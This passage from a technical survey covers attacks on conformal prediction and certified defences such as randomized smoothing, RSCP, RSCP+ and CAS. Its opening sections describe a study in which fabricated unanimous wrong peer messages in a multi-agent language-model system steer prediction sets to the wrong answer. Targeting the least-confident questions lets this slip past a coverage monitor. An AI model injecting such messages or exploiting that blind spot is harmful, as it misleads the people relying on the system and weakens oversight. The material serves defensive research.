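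Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.60 when it answers alone. After reading the agents' messages, it gives the right option 0.20 and the wrong option 0.75. With a threshold of 0.70, the prediction set changes from the right answer alone to the wrong answer alone. The attacker only needs to be able to write to the channel that carries the agents' messages, and doesn't need access to the model's weights, its probabilities or the calibration data.

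The main experiment used four open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The experiment used the HPS score and a 90% coverage target. With one threshold for all four models, coverage was 90.0% without peers and 73.9% with unanimous wrong peers. With a 95% target, coverage fell to 86.4% when the peers were wrong. With a 99% target, coverage didn't fall, because the sets already contained almost every option.

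Hu and Su included controls to separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of having peers. Coverage was about 94% both when the peers disagreed with one another and when they all gave the right answer. Giving one of the wrong peers a title such as "lab supervisor" made little difference. In a larger run with six models and seven types of task, coverage fell to 69.8% when all the peers gave the same wrong answer.

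The change in coverage differed greatly between questions. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor by averaging their probabilities, then sorted the questions by the probability this predictor gave the right answer without peers. In the tenth of questions just inside the threshold, which they call the targeted band, coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4%, while coverage over all questions fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. For the 30% of questions on which the predictor was most confident, coverage fell only from 100% to 97.3%. In the tenth of questions outside the threshold, coverage was already low, and it rose from 13.4% to 23.6%.

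An attacker needs the right answers to identify the targeted band, but can still attack without them. Hu and Su simulated an attacker who first sends the system clean queries and then attacks only the 10% of questions on which the system is least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, a loss of about 40 points. An appendix to the paper lists 79.3% and 53.5% for an attacker who probes the system, so the loss could be closer to 26 points. The attacker also still needs a wrong option for the peers to support. The experiment always used a wrong option, but an attacker who picked one of four at random would choose the right answer a quarter of the time.

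A monitor of marginal coverage can easily miss this targeted attack. Losing 40 points of coverage on a tenth of the questions lowers the average by only four points, and overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 86.0%. If true coverage is 90%, an estimate from 100 labelled answers has a standard error of three points, so a measured 86% could be mistaken for sampling error. An attack on every question is easier to notice. The 76% coverage that Hu and Su describe as reassuring is more than four standard errors below the target.

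Even an attack on every question can leave marginal coverage almost unchanged. For Gemma, it was 90.0% without peers and 90.1% with them, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. In the targeted band, coverage fell from 86.6% to 70.6%.

The drop in a model's coverage depends on how far the messages shift its probabilities, not on its initial confidence. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma both started with an average probability of about 0.76 for the right answer. Messages from wrong peers lowered it by 0.75 for Qwen and by 0.15 for Gemma. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under attack was 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 90% for Gemma. Coverage for the larger Qwen2.5-32B was about as low as for the 7B model, at 63%.

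These misses matter most when software acts on the sets. Hu and Su tested a rule from earlier work on multi-agent debate, under which the system acts by itself if the set contains one answer and otherwise asks a person. On 12.1% of the questions where peers had changed the top answer from right to wrong, the combined predictor returned only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the share was 71.4%. APS avoided such errors only because its sets contained nearly all four options on average. Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored 90% coverage but produced larger sets and far fewer automatic decisions.

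The direction of these results is better established than their size. The combined predictor's figures come from about 300 questions, so a tenth of them is only about 30, and coverage in the targeted band had a standard deviation of about 21 points across random splits of the data. The peers were fabricated, and Hu and Su leave an attack on a deployed system to future work. All the models date from 2024, so the experiments don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would respond.

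### Perturbations that must remain valid traffic

Unlike a perturbed image, a perturbed record of network traffic may describe something impossible. For instance, if an attacker changes a connection's packet count, its packet rate has to change too. In the experiments in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, a language model reads a description of each connection and classifies it as normal traffic or a type of attack. To avoid impossible records, a correction step follows each change to a feature under the attacker's control, such as the number of packets sent. This step restores whole numbers and permitted ranges and recalculates the quantities that depend on the altered ones.

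This makes each record internally consistent, but doesn't prove that real packets could produce it. The perturbation limit applies before the correction step, so recalculated features can change by more than the limit.

Random valid perturbations were enough to push coverage below the 95% target. The model was LLaMA3-8B, with a threshold calibrated on 300 clean records. At two perturbation strengths, coverage was 84% to 85% on the HIKARI dataset, 36% to 39% on CIC-IDS and 8% to 9% on RT-IoT. The differences reflect how well the classifier withstood the noise. It still ranked the true label first for more than 90% of HIKARI records, but for about 31% in CIC-IDS and 15% in RT-IoT. XGBoost, a conventional classifier, showed the same pattern, so the weakness isn't limited to language models.

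A stronger attacker can query the model for the true label's score. The attacker tries a random valid perturbation in each of 20 rounds and keeps the one that worsens the score most. On RT-IoT, at the smaller of the two strengths, the accuracy of three language models fell from over 99% to between 5% and 12%, and coverage fell to between 0% and 0.6%. The attacker used no gradients and didn't know the threshold. The paper's defence bases the score only on features the attacker can't affect.

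### Aims, knowledge and effects

The table compares the attacks by the attacker's goal and requirements. Unless otherwise noted, the threshold is computed from clean data and the target coverage is 90%.

| Attack | Aim | What the attacker needs | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Exclude the true label | Weights, true label | Coverage of 27–38% with ResNet networks |
| SmoothAdv on smoothed scores | Exclude the true label | Weights, true label, type of noise | Coverage of 87–88% |
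| OPSA | Enlarge the set | Weights, true label | 2.00 to 7.29 labels on the FGSM-trained network, with calibration on attacked images |
| Wrong peers on every question | Exclude the right answer | Access to messages, a wrong option | Coverage from 90.1% to 75.7% |
| Wrong peers on the least-confident tenth | Exclude the right answer on chosen questions | The same, plus clean queries | Coverage from 92.2% to 51.9% on those questions |
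| Random changes to traffic (target 95%) | Disturb the score | Control of some features | Coverage of 8–85%, depending on the dataset |
| Score queries on traffic (target 95%) | Exclude the true label | Control of some features, true label, its score | Coverage of 0–0.6% on RT-IoT |

Comparing these effects doesn't show which attacks are stronger, because the models, data and permitted changes differ. An attacker without gradients produced the lowest coverage, but the traffic classifier it targeted was so fragile that random changes alone had reduced coverage to 9%.

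Keeping the weights secret stops PGD, SmoothAdv and OPSA from computing gradients directly, but gives no protection against the peer messages or the traffic attacks. Hiding the model's confidence as well gives little further protection against an attacker who chooses which questions to target. Hu and Su simulated an attacker who sees only the prediction sets and targets the questions with the largest sets. Coverage on those questions fell by 37.9 points, compared with 40.2 for an attacker who could see the confidence. It fell by 36.4 points when the attacker never queried the system and chose questions with a separate language model, and by 14.3 points when a tenth of the questions were chosen at random.

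## How a bound on the score restores coverage

A defender who knows how far an attacker can move the score can restore coverage without knowing the specific perturbation. Most certified defences rely on this idea, which Gendler and colleagues introduced to conformal prediction.

### Adding the bound to the threshold

Suppose that no allowed perturbation can raise a label's score by more than a constant M:

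s(x̃, y) ≤ s(x, y) + M for every x̃ in B(x)

Later sections explain how defenders obtain M, either by smoothing the score with random noise or by verifying the network. Given M, the defender calibrates on clean data as usual, which gives the threshold q, and then admits every label that scores at most q + M. The proof that this restores coverage takes one line, here in the form that Yan and colleagues give it, with C for the ordinary set and C̄ for the enlarged one:

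y ∈ C(x) ⇒ s(x, y) ≤ q ⇒ s(x̃, y) ≤ q + M ⇒ y ∈ C̄(x̃)

If the ordinary set covers the clean input, the enlarged set covers every perturbed version of it. The ordinary set covers the clean input with probability at least 1−α, because the clean input is exchangeable with the calibration set. The enlarged set therefore has robust coverage of at least 1−α.

The proof needs exchangeability only for the clean input x, which the defender may never see. The step from x to the perturbed input x̃ involves no probability and holds for every point in the ball, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker knows the weights, the threshold or the calibration data.

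In the running example q is 0.70. If M is 0.15, the threshold becomes 0.85, and a label enters the set when its probability is at least 0.15 instead of 0.30. Suppose the photograph with probabilities cat 0.50, dog 0.32, fox 0.12 and rabbit 0.06 shows a dog. The dog scores 0.68 on the clean image, and an attacker can raise this to 0.83 at most, so the label stays in the set. The set for the clean image is still {cat, dog}, because the fox scores 0.88. But the photograph for which the model gave each animal a probability of 0.25 used to have an empty set, and it now gets all four labels. The largest possible set grows from three labels to four. If M were 0.30 or more, the threshold would reach 1 and every set would contain all four labels.

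The same argument works in regression. If a perturbation can move the prediction f(x) by at most M, it can raise the absolute residual by at most M, so the defender widens the interval by M on each side.

Random scores complicate the proof. With APS, a label near the threshold may enter the clean set for some values of the random number u and not for others, so whether the ordinary set covers the clean input can depend on u. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) therefore compare probabilities, requiring the true label to be at least as likely to enter the robust set on the perturbed input as the ordinary set on the clean one.

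### A separate bound for each input

A constant M must be large enough to cover the input whose score is easiest to move. Many inputs are more stable, and Zargarbashi and colleagues generalise the argument by bounding the score separately around each input. The defender can compute these bounds at prediction time or in advance, on the calibration set.

**At prediction time.** The defender keeps the ordinary threshold q and replaces each label's score with a lower bound on its score over the inverted ball:

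s↓(x̃, y) ≤ s(x′, y) for every x′ in B⁻¹(x̃)

A label y enters the prediction set if s↓(x̃, y) ≤ q. The clean input x lies in the inverted ball, so this lower bound can't exceed the clean score. If the clean score is at most q, the lower bound is too, and the label enters the set.

Suppose the dog scores 0.76 and the fox 0.84 on an attacked version of the dog photograph. With the constant M, both labels enter the prediction set, because both scores are below 0.85. Now suppose a certificate for this image gives lower bounds of 0.66 for the dog and 0.78 for the fox. Only the dog then enters, because only the dog could have scored 0.70 or less on the clean image.

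**On the calibration set.** Here the defender replaces each calibration score with an upper bound over the ordinary ball around that clean input:

s↑(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≥ s(x′, yᵢ) for every x′ in B(xᵢ)

The defender sets the threshold q↑ to the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these upper bounds and compares the observed score with it at prediction time. The proof by Jeary and colleagues applies the rank argument to worst-case scores, where an example's worst-case score is the highest value its score reaches anywhere in its ball. These worst-case scores are exchangeable because the same rule produces all of them from exchangeable clean examples. The test example's worst-case score is therefore at most q↑ with probability at least 1−α, and the attacked score can't exceed the worst-case score. Loose bounds only raise q↑, so the defender may use a fast, crude certificate for some calibration points and an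 exact one for others.

This version doesn't guarantee containment for each input. Suppose that q↑ is 0.80. If the true label scores 0.69 on the clean photograph and 0.83 under the worst attack, it is in the ordinary set, but an attacker can remove it from the robust one. If it scores 0.74 on the clean photograph and 0.78 under the worst attack, it is missing from the ordinary set, but no attacker can remove it from the robust one. The robust guarantee is still 1−α overall, but it favors inputs whose scores change little under attack over those whose scores change more.

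The two versions also differ in how many bounds they need. At prediction time, the defender must bound every label's score because the true label is unknown. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, 10,000 queries require ten million bounds, although a network verifier can bound all the labels of one image in a single run. On the calibration set, the true labels are known, so 1,000 calibration points require 1,000 bounds, and new queries require none. But q↑ applies to only one perturbation ball, so a defender who wants a larger radius must certify the whole calibration set again.

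When M is constant, the two versions give identical sets, as Massena and colleagues point out. Subtracting M from every test score has the same effect as adding M to every calibration score.

### How much coverage an ordinary predictor keeps

The bound also limits how far coverage can fall if the prediction sets are not enlarged. If the threshold stays at q and no attack can raise a score by more than M, the true label remains in the set under every attack whenever its clean score is at most q − M. Coverage under attack is then at least the share of clean examples with scores that low. In the running example, q − M is 0.55, so if 80% of all clean examples score 0.55 or less, no attack in the ball can push coverage below 80%.

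The true share is unknown, so Gendler and colleagues estimate it from the calibration scores. They set τ to the highest level whose quantile is no greater than q − M. If q − M is 0.55 and 80 of the 99 calibration scores are at most 0.55, τ is 80%. According to their Theorem 2, coverage under attack is at least τ.

Massena and colleagues found a mistake in this result. Coverage averaged over calibration sets is a fixed number, but τ changes with the calibration set. By chance, 85 scores might fall below the cut-off, giving a "guarantee" of 85% when the attack can reduce coverage to 80%. The proof's rank argument works only if the level is chosen before looking at the scores.

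Their correction uses m further labelled examples, drawn independently of the calibration set. The defender checks whether an upper bound on each example's true-label score over the ball is at most q. The share that passes estimates the lowest possible coverage, and a binomial confidence limit allows for sampling error. On CIFAR-10, Massena and colleagues used 5,000 evaluation images and allowed a failure probability of one in 10,000. If 80% of those images passed, the guaranteed coverage would be about 77%.

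The corrected result holds for every radius simultaneously, so the defender can plot guaranteed coverage against attack strength and see where the guarantee becomes too weak. It also applies to the particular threshold in use rather than an average over calibration sets. But it requires independent draws from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

### Where the excess size comes from

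The enlarged threshold applies to every input, including those that nobody has attacked. On clean data its coverage is the probability that the true label scores at most q + M, which is usually higher than 1−α. If F is the distribution function of the true label's clean score and f is its density, Yan and colleagues approximate the difference as

excess coverage = F(q + M) − F(q) ≈ M · f(q)

Suppose six of the 99 calibration scores in the running example lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The density there is about 0.4. Multiplying it by the interval's width, 0.15, gives an excess coverage of six percentage points, so the sets cover about 96% of clean inputs instead of 90%.

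The approximation is accurate only when M is small. Yan and colleagues tested it on an artificial problem with two labels and a one-dimensional input. In one setting, it predicted an excess of 7.9 points, and the true excess was 8.0. In two other settings with less smoothing, and therefore a larger M, it predicted 25 and 79 points. The true excess was 10 in both, because coverage can't exceed 100%.

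A smaller M doesn't by itself reduce the excess. Halving every score halves M but doubles the density, and the prediction sets stay the same. To reduce the excess, a defender has to make the score harder to move relative to its spread, or change the distribution of scores so that fewer examples fall just above the threshold.

Most of the labels added by raising the threshold from q to q + M are wrong, so excess coverage only indirectly measures how much larger the prediction sets become. On CIFAR-10, with a smoothed HPS score, Yan and colleagues found that raising the threshold increased the average set size from 1.48 labels to 2.11. Reshaping the score to lower the density near the threshold cut the increase from 0.63 labels to 0.31.

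How much smaller the prediction sets could be depends on the attacker. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that if an attacker can raise every score by M, then q + M is the smallest threshold that guarantees coverage in the worst case. The sets are larger than necessary when scores can't rise that far, when certificates overstate the possible rise, or when nobody attacks the input. In the experiments of Gendler and colleagues, the robust sets were about as large on clean images as on attacked ones.

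Gendler and colleagues suggest running an attack detector first and enlarging the sets only for the inputs it flags. This would make the average set smaller, but the ordinary threshold would apply to any attacked input the detector missed. The combined system would therefore have a robust guarantee only if the defender could bound how often the detector misses an attack.

### What the argument leaves out

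The bound applies only inside the chosen ball. If an attacker exceeds the radius and can raise scores by 0.20 when the defender allowed for 0.15, the true label is guaranteed to stay in the prediction set only if its clean score was at most 0.65. Coverage may then fall below 90%, though not necessarily far below. For a different kind of change, such as rotating the image, there may be no useful bound.

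If up to 2% of test inputs may change without any limit, a defender can use a result from Aolaritei and colleagues and raise the quantile level by two percentage points before adding M. With 99 calibration scores, the threshold becomes the 92nd smallest score plus 0.15.

The proof also relies on the ordinary threshold q giving the intended coverage on clean inputs. If an attacker has poisoned the calibration set so that q gives only 85% coverage on clean inputs, adding M preserves 85% under evasion rather than the intended 90%. Zargarbashi and colleagues correct the threshold for poisoning in a separate step, which a defender can combine with either kind of protection against evasion.

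The argument also doesn't even out coverage between groups. When containment holds for each input, a group keeps at least the coverage that the ordinary sets gave it on clean data, but if that was 70%, the group is guaranteed only 70% under attack. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Gendler and colleagues, HPS covered four of the ten classes too rarely, while coverage with APS was much steadier across classes. With certification on the calibration set, a group whose scores are unusually easy to move can even fall below its original coverage while more stable groups gain coverage.

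## Smoothing the score with random noise

The containment argument needs a proved limit on how far an attacker can raise the score, and an ordinary neural network doesn't provide a useful one. Gendler and colleagues get one by using randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image, scores each copy and averages the results. The average changes slowly as the image changes, even if the network's own score changes sharply.

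### Why the average changes slowly

Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every colour value. The noisy copies of the clean image x form a cloud around x. If an attacker moves the image to x̃, a distance r away, the copies form an identical cloud centred slightly to one side. To the extent that the two clouds overlap, they contribute equally to both averages. Only the part that doesn't overlap can make a difference, and because the score lies between 0 and 1, the average can't change by more than the size of that part. This is the total variation distance between the clouds:

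2Φ(r/2σ) − 1

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, the distance is 0.197, so no attack in the ball can raise the averaged score by more than about 0.20.

The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, because only the noise along the line from x to x̃ matters. On a CIFAR-10 image with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a typical noise vector with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14, more than a hundred times the length of the attacker's perturbation.

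A sharper bound uses the average itself. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), which introduced the SmoothAdv attack, considers all scores with values from 0 to 1 and a given average p at x, and finds the one whose average rises fastest as the image moves. Noisy copies that lie furthest in the direction of the move become more common, so the worst score is 1 for all copies beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction and 0 for the rest. Any other score with the same average has some of its high values before the boundary, and shifting them beyond it would make the average rise faster.

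For this worst score, the effect of an attack is easy to calculate. If p is 0.70, then 70% of the noisy copies lie beyond the boundary, which puts x itself 0.52σ past it. An attacker who moves the image another 0.125, or 0.5σ, in the same direction puts it 1.02σ past the boundary, and 85% of the copies now lie beyond it. In general, the average on the attacked image is at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ )

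where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. At this radius an average of 0.40 can rise to 0.60, but an average of 0.95 can rise only to 0.98. The bound requires no knowledge of the network's weights or architecture. It is loose when the real score looks nothing like the worst one.

### The RSCP score and algorithm

Gendler and colleagues call their method randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). Its score is

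s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹( average of s(x + v, y) over Gaussian noise v )

The base score s can be HPS, APS or any other score between 0 and 1. Applying Φ⁻¹ turns the bound above into a constant. The transformed score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever its starting value, so an attacker with radius r can raise it by at most r/σ. This is the M in the containment argument.

The algorithm has four steps.

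1. Train a classifier, preferably on images with the same kind of noise.
2. For each calibration example, draw noise vectors, average the true label's score over the noisy copies and apply Φ⁻¹.
3. Compute the threshold q from these scores in the usual way.
4. For a new image, compute the smoothed score of every label in the same way, and admit those that score at most q + r/σ.

In the running example, suppose the threshold for the averaged HPS score is 0.70, which is Φ⁻¹(0.70) = 0.52 on the RSCP scale. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, the threshold rises by r/σ = 0.5 to 1.02, which corresponds to an averaged score of about 0.85. This is the same limit as in the earlier example with M = 0.15, but it now applies to probabilities averaged over the noisy copies.

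Gendler and colleagues used 256 noisy copies per image for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 64 for ImageNet. They used the same copies for every label, so the number of model runs doesn't grow with the number of classes. When the graphics card processed all copies in one batch, computing a prediction set took 0.031 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.019 for ordinary conformal prediction. Processing the copies one at a time took 4.9 seconds.

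The defender has to choose σ. More noise lowers r/σ but also obscures the image. Even for ResNets trained on noisy images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack was 75% at σ = 0.25, 64% at 0.5 and 48% at 1. Gendler and colleagues found that σ = 2r worked well on all three datasets. When the network was trained only on clean images, the guarantee still held, but the prediction sets contained nine of the ten CIFAR-10 labels on average.

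### The sampling error that RSCP left out

The 1/σ limit applies to the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a neural network. RSCP uses an average over a finite number of copies, known as a Monte Carlo estimate, as if it were exact. In the example, suppose an attack raises the true label's exact average to 0.84. The limit is 0.85, so the label should stay in the set. But an estimate from 256 copies could easily be 0.86, which would remove the label.

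Gendler and colleagues mentioned a bound on this error as future work. Yan and colleagues showed that without such a bound, the guarantee doesn't hold for the algorithm as people run it. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the uncorrected sets as valid only asymptotically, as the number of copies grows without limit. The flaw is in the proof, and tests haven't revealed a failure in practice. When Yan and colleagues attacked uncorrected RSCP with SmoothAdv, its coverage with the HPS score was between 93% and 94% on all three datasets, above the 90% target, though a stronger attack might lower it.

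Putting an error bound on every estimate would solve the problem only if all the bounds for the calibration scores held at once, because the threshold depends on all of those scores. Yan and colleagues give the example of 10,000 calibration scores, each with a bound that holds with probability 0.999. The probability that all the bounds hold is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005.

### RSCP+

Yan and colleagues avoid the problem with their method RSCP+, which uses the estimate itself as the score. As with APS, the randomness is harmless because calibration and test examples get their noise in the same way. The calibration estimates are therefore exchangeable with the estimate the clean test image would give, and the threshold needs no correction for sampling error.

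What remains is to connect two estimates for a single test image, one for the clean version and one for the attacked version. Three inequalities do this for the true label:

1. The exact average on the clean image is at most the clean estimate plus h.
2. The exact average on the attacked image is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(clean average) + r/σ).
3. The estimate on the attacked image is at most the attacked average plus h.

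The second always holds. The first and third follow from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the mean of N independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expectation. Each fails with probability at most β if

h = √( ln(1/β) / 2N )

Together they fail with probability at most 2β. To make up for this, the defender calibrates at the level 1−α+2β instead of 1−α. If q is the resulting threshold, RSCP+ admits every label whose estimate on the observed image is at most

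Φ( Φ⁻¹(q + h) + r/σ ) + h

The clean image's estimate appears only in the proof, so the defender never has to compute it. Two error bounds are enough for any number of labels, because coverage only requires the prediction set to contain the true label.

Yan and colleagues use N = 256 and β = 0.001, which gives h = 0.116 and a calibration level of 90.2%. Suppose the threshold at this level is again 0.70. Adding h raises it to 0.816, the allowance for the attack raises it to 0.919, and adding h again raises it to 1.035. No averaged score can exceed 1, so every prediction set contains every label.

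The number of copies determines whether the sets are of any use:

| Noisy copies | h | Highest score admitted | Lowest average probability admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.116 | 1.035 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.943 | 0.06 |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 0.896 | 0.10 |
| Exact average | 0 | 0.847 | 0.15 |

With 256 copies, the corrections for sampling error raise the threshold more than the protection against the attacker does. At r = 0, the corrections would raise it from 0.70 to 0.93, whereas protecting against the attack alone would raise it only to 0.85. Halving h takes four times as many copies. Tolerating more failures hardly helps, since β = 0.01 still gives a limit just above 1 and also raises the calibration level to 92%.

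For this ratio of r to σ, 256 copies give trivial sets whenever the threshold q is above about 0.64. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, RSCP+ with 256 copies returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet, with both HPS and APS.

Under the formula for h, making β 10,000 times smaller, from 0.001 to one in ten million, increases h by only about half. Bounding a whole calibration set is therefore more feasible than the figure of 0.00005 suggests. Zargarbashi and colleagues later did this by dividing the permitted failure probability among the calibration scores.

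### Reshaping the score before smoothing

The sampling corrections have a fixed size on a scale from 0 to 1, so they do less harm when the scores of right and wrong labels are far apart. With HPS, these scores are often close together. In the photograph of the dog, the dog scores 0.68, the fox 0.88 and the rabbit 0.94, and a correction of 0.116 on each side covers most of the distance between them.

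Yan and colleagues therefore reshape the base score before smoothing it, with a method they call post-training transformation (PTT). The 1/σ limit still applies because it holds for any score between 0 and 1, whereas reshaping the smoothed score afterwards could break it. As long as the transformation never reverses the order of two scores, ordinary conformal prediction gives the same sets as before, apart from ties.

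PTT has two steps. The first replaces each score with its rank among the true-label scores of 500 held-out examples, divided by 500. A score higher than 90% of them becomes 0.90. This spreads the true labels' scores evenly between 0 and 1, whatever their original distribution. The second step applies a steep sigmoid function centred on the target coverage:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−400 · (rank − 0.90)))

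A rank of 0.89 becomes 0.02, a rank of 0.90 becomes 0.5, and a rank of 0.91 becomes 0.98. Scores that were crowded around the threshold are now spread across the scale. The held-out examples must be separate from the calibration set. Calibration and test scores go through the same transformation, so they remain exchangeable.

After smoothing, a label's score is roughly the share of noisy copies on which it fits worse than 90% of true labels do. Suppose that this 90% cut-off is an HPS score of 0.70, and that the cat's score exceeds it on 15% of noisy copies of the dog photograph, the dog's on 45%, the fox's on 96% and the rabbit's on 99%. If the calibration threshold for these shares is 0.50, RSCP+ with 256 copies includes every label whose share is at most 0.90. The prediction set is then {cat, dog}, whereas without PTT it contained all four animals. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later used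 scores that are exactly 0 or 1 on each copy.

A second improvement uses the empirical Bernstein inequality instead of Hoeffding's inequality for one of the two corrections. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the observed variance, so it gives a smaller correction when a label scores about the same on every copy. With 256 copies and β = 0.001, the correction is smaller than Hoeffding's 0.116 if the scores have a standard deviation below about 0.19. This works only for the observed image's correction, because the defender has no noisy copies of the clean image from which to measure a variance.

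### How large the corrected sets are

Yan and colleagues tested RSCP+ at 90% target coverage, using ResNet-110 for the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives average set sizes for the HPS score, and the corrected methods use 256 copies. The ImageNet result with PTT also uses the Bernstein bound.

| Dataset | r | σ | RSCP, uncorrected | RSCP+ | RSCP+ with PTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
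| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2.11 | 10 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 14.3 | 100 | 26.1 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.5 | 16.6 | 1,000 | 59.1 |

The uncorrected sizes are for attacked images, so the comparison with the other columns is approximate. On ImageNet, PTT with Hoeffding's inequality alone still gave all 1,000 labels. With APS, it gave 94.7 labels, or 70.9 with the Bernstein bound. The transformation adds about 10% to the time to compute the scores and requires no retraining. Yan and colleagues also propose a training method to make robust sets smaller.

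More copies reduce the sizes further, most of all where there are many classes:

| Copies, with PTT and HPS | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.29 | 26.1 | 59.1 |
| 512 | 2.09 | 13.6 | 19.7 |
| 1,024 | 1.95 | 12.4 | 10.3 |

With 4,096 copies, the average set size on CIFAR-10 falls to 1.82, close to the 1.78 that PTT gives without correcting for sampling error. A valid guarantee therefore adds little to set size if the defender can run the model thousands of times per image.

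The averages combine repetitions with much smaller prediction sets and repetitions in which the sets contain every label. Yan and colleagues repeated each experiment with 50 random divisions of the data into calibration and test sets. The ImageNet average of 59.1 has a standard deviation of 136 across these repetitions, which they attribute to trivial predictions, meaning sets that contain every label. A single repetition that returned all 1,000 labels would account for nearly all of this variation, and the other 49 would then average about 40. A small rise in the threshold can cause such a jump by pushing the final limit past 1, which lets in every label.

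Jeary and colleagues tested both methods independently and found the problem was worse. They used 1,024 copies and smaller radii, 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. RSCP+ again returned every label on all three datasets. With PTT, the sets averaged 8.4 of 10 labels on CIFAR-10, 26.4 of 100 on CIFAR-100 and 90.6 of 200 on TinyImageNet. Whether these sets were informative or trivial depended heavily on which examples were in the held-out sample.

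Two differences in the set-up probably explain why PTT did less well. Jeary and colleagues didn't train their networks on noisy images. They also drew a new held-out sample for each repetition, whereas Yan and colleagues kept the same one, so Yan and colleagues' standard deviations don't include the variation between held-out samples. With 500 examples, the cut-off meant for the 90th percentile typically misses it by more than one percentage point. If the cut-off falls at the 88th percentile, 12% of true labels score above it. When the noise is weak, most of these labels score above the cut-off on nearly every noisy copy, so the calibration threshold is close to 1 and the sets become trivial.

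Yan and colleagues acknowledge that PTT isn't guaranteed to help. They constructed a two-label problem in which it increased the average set size slightly, from 0.525 to 0.529, but they consider such cases rare in practice.

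## Smaller sets and fewer model runs with smoothing

RSCP and RSCP+ average each label's scores over the noisy copies. With a valid correction for sampling error, this average is useful only if the defender runs the model hundreds or thousands of times per image. Later methods get smaller sets from fewer runs by replacing the average with the whole distribution of noisy scores, the share of scores within a threshold, or the score of a single noisy copy.

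### The whole distribution instead of the average

Suppose a label's scores average 0.40 over noisy copies of the input, and r/σ is 0.5. A bound based only on the average has to allow for a rise to 0.60, because 40% of the copies might score 1 and the rest 0.

Suppose the defender also knows that half of the copies score 0.30 and half score 0.50. The share of copies above 0.30 is 50%, and an attack can raise it to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.50) + 0.5), or 69%. The share above 0.50 is zero and, by the same formula, remains zero under attack. The attacked average is therefore at most 0.31 × 0.30 + 0.69 × 0.50 = 0.44.

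Zargarbashi and colleagues built their 2024 method CAS (CDF-aware sets) on this idea. The CDF, or cumulative distribution function, gives the share of scores at or below each value. The defender divides the range from 0 to 1 at cut points b₁ < b₂ < … < b_m, with b₁ = 0 and b_m = 1, and finds the share G_j of noisy copies that score above each b_j. The attacked average is then at most

sum over j from 1 to m−1 of (b_{j+1} − b_j) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(G_j) + r/σ )

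The formula rounds each score up to the next cut point, so more cut points give a tighter bound. Extra cut points add almost no computation, because they all use the same noisy copies.

The shares are estimates, so they need a correction for sampling error. CAS uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of the whole distribution at once. With 10,000 copies, the error is at most about 0.02 at every cut point, with probability at least 0.999. The defender certifies the calibration scores, splits the permitted failure probability between those scores and the test image's labels, and raises the calibration level to compensate.

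Without correction, CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP at every radius tested, and its advantage grew with the radius. With the correction and 10,000 copies, RSCP's sets on CIFAR-10 grew to almost all ten labels at large radii, while CAS's stayed small. The 2024 paper gives only uncorrected results for ImageNet. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later ran CAS on ImageNet with the correction and 2,000 copies, it returned all 1,000 labels at 90% target coverage. CAS gets a tighter bound by using the whole distribution, but it still needs many copies to estimate that distribution.

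### Noise for words and links

CAS uses sparse smoothing for binary data, where Gaussian noise makes little sense. Sparse smoothing flips each bit at random, with different probabilities for zeros and ones because such data are mostly zeros. Suppose a document contains 50 words from a vocabulary of 2,000. Flipping 60% of all bits would add about 1,170 false words. Flipping 60% of the ones but only 1% of the zeros would remove about 30 words and add about 20.

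To bound what an attack can do, the defender groups the noisy copies by how many of the attacked bits have the value the attack gave them. With at most r_a additions and r_d deletions, this gives r_a + r_d + 1 groups. Within a group, the ratio of a copy's probability under the attacked input to its probability under the clean input is the same for every copy. In the worst case, the good scores fall in the groups where this ratio is lowest, so the defender fills the groups in that order until they hold the known share. The calculation takes at most a few milliseconds.

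For example, suppose that 90% of a document's noisy copies score within some threshold, and the attacker deletes one word.

| | Clean document | Attacked document |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy contains the word | 40% | 1% |
| Noisy copy lacks the word | 60% | 99% |

In the worst case, the 90% consists of all the copies that contain the word and five sixths of those that lack it. Under attack, these make up 1% + (5/6) × 99% = 83.5%. If the attacker adds a word instead, the clean document's copies contain it 1% of the time and the attacked document's copies 40% of the time. The same calculation then gives a lower share, 54.5%, because the noise keeps an added word fairly often but rarely produces it by chance.

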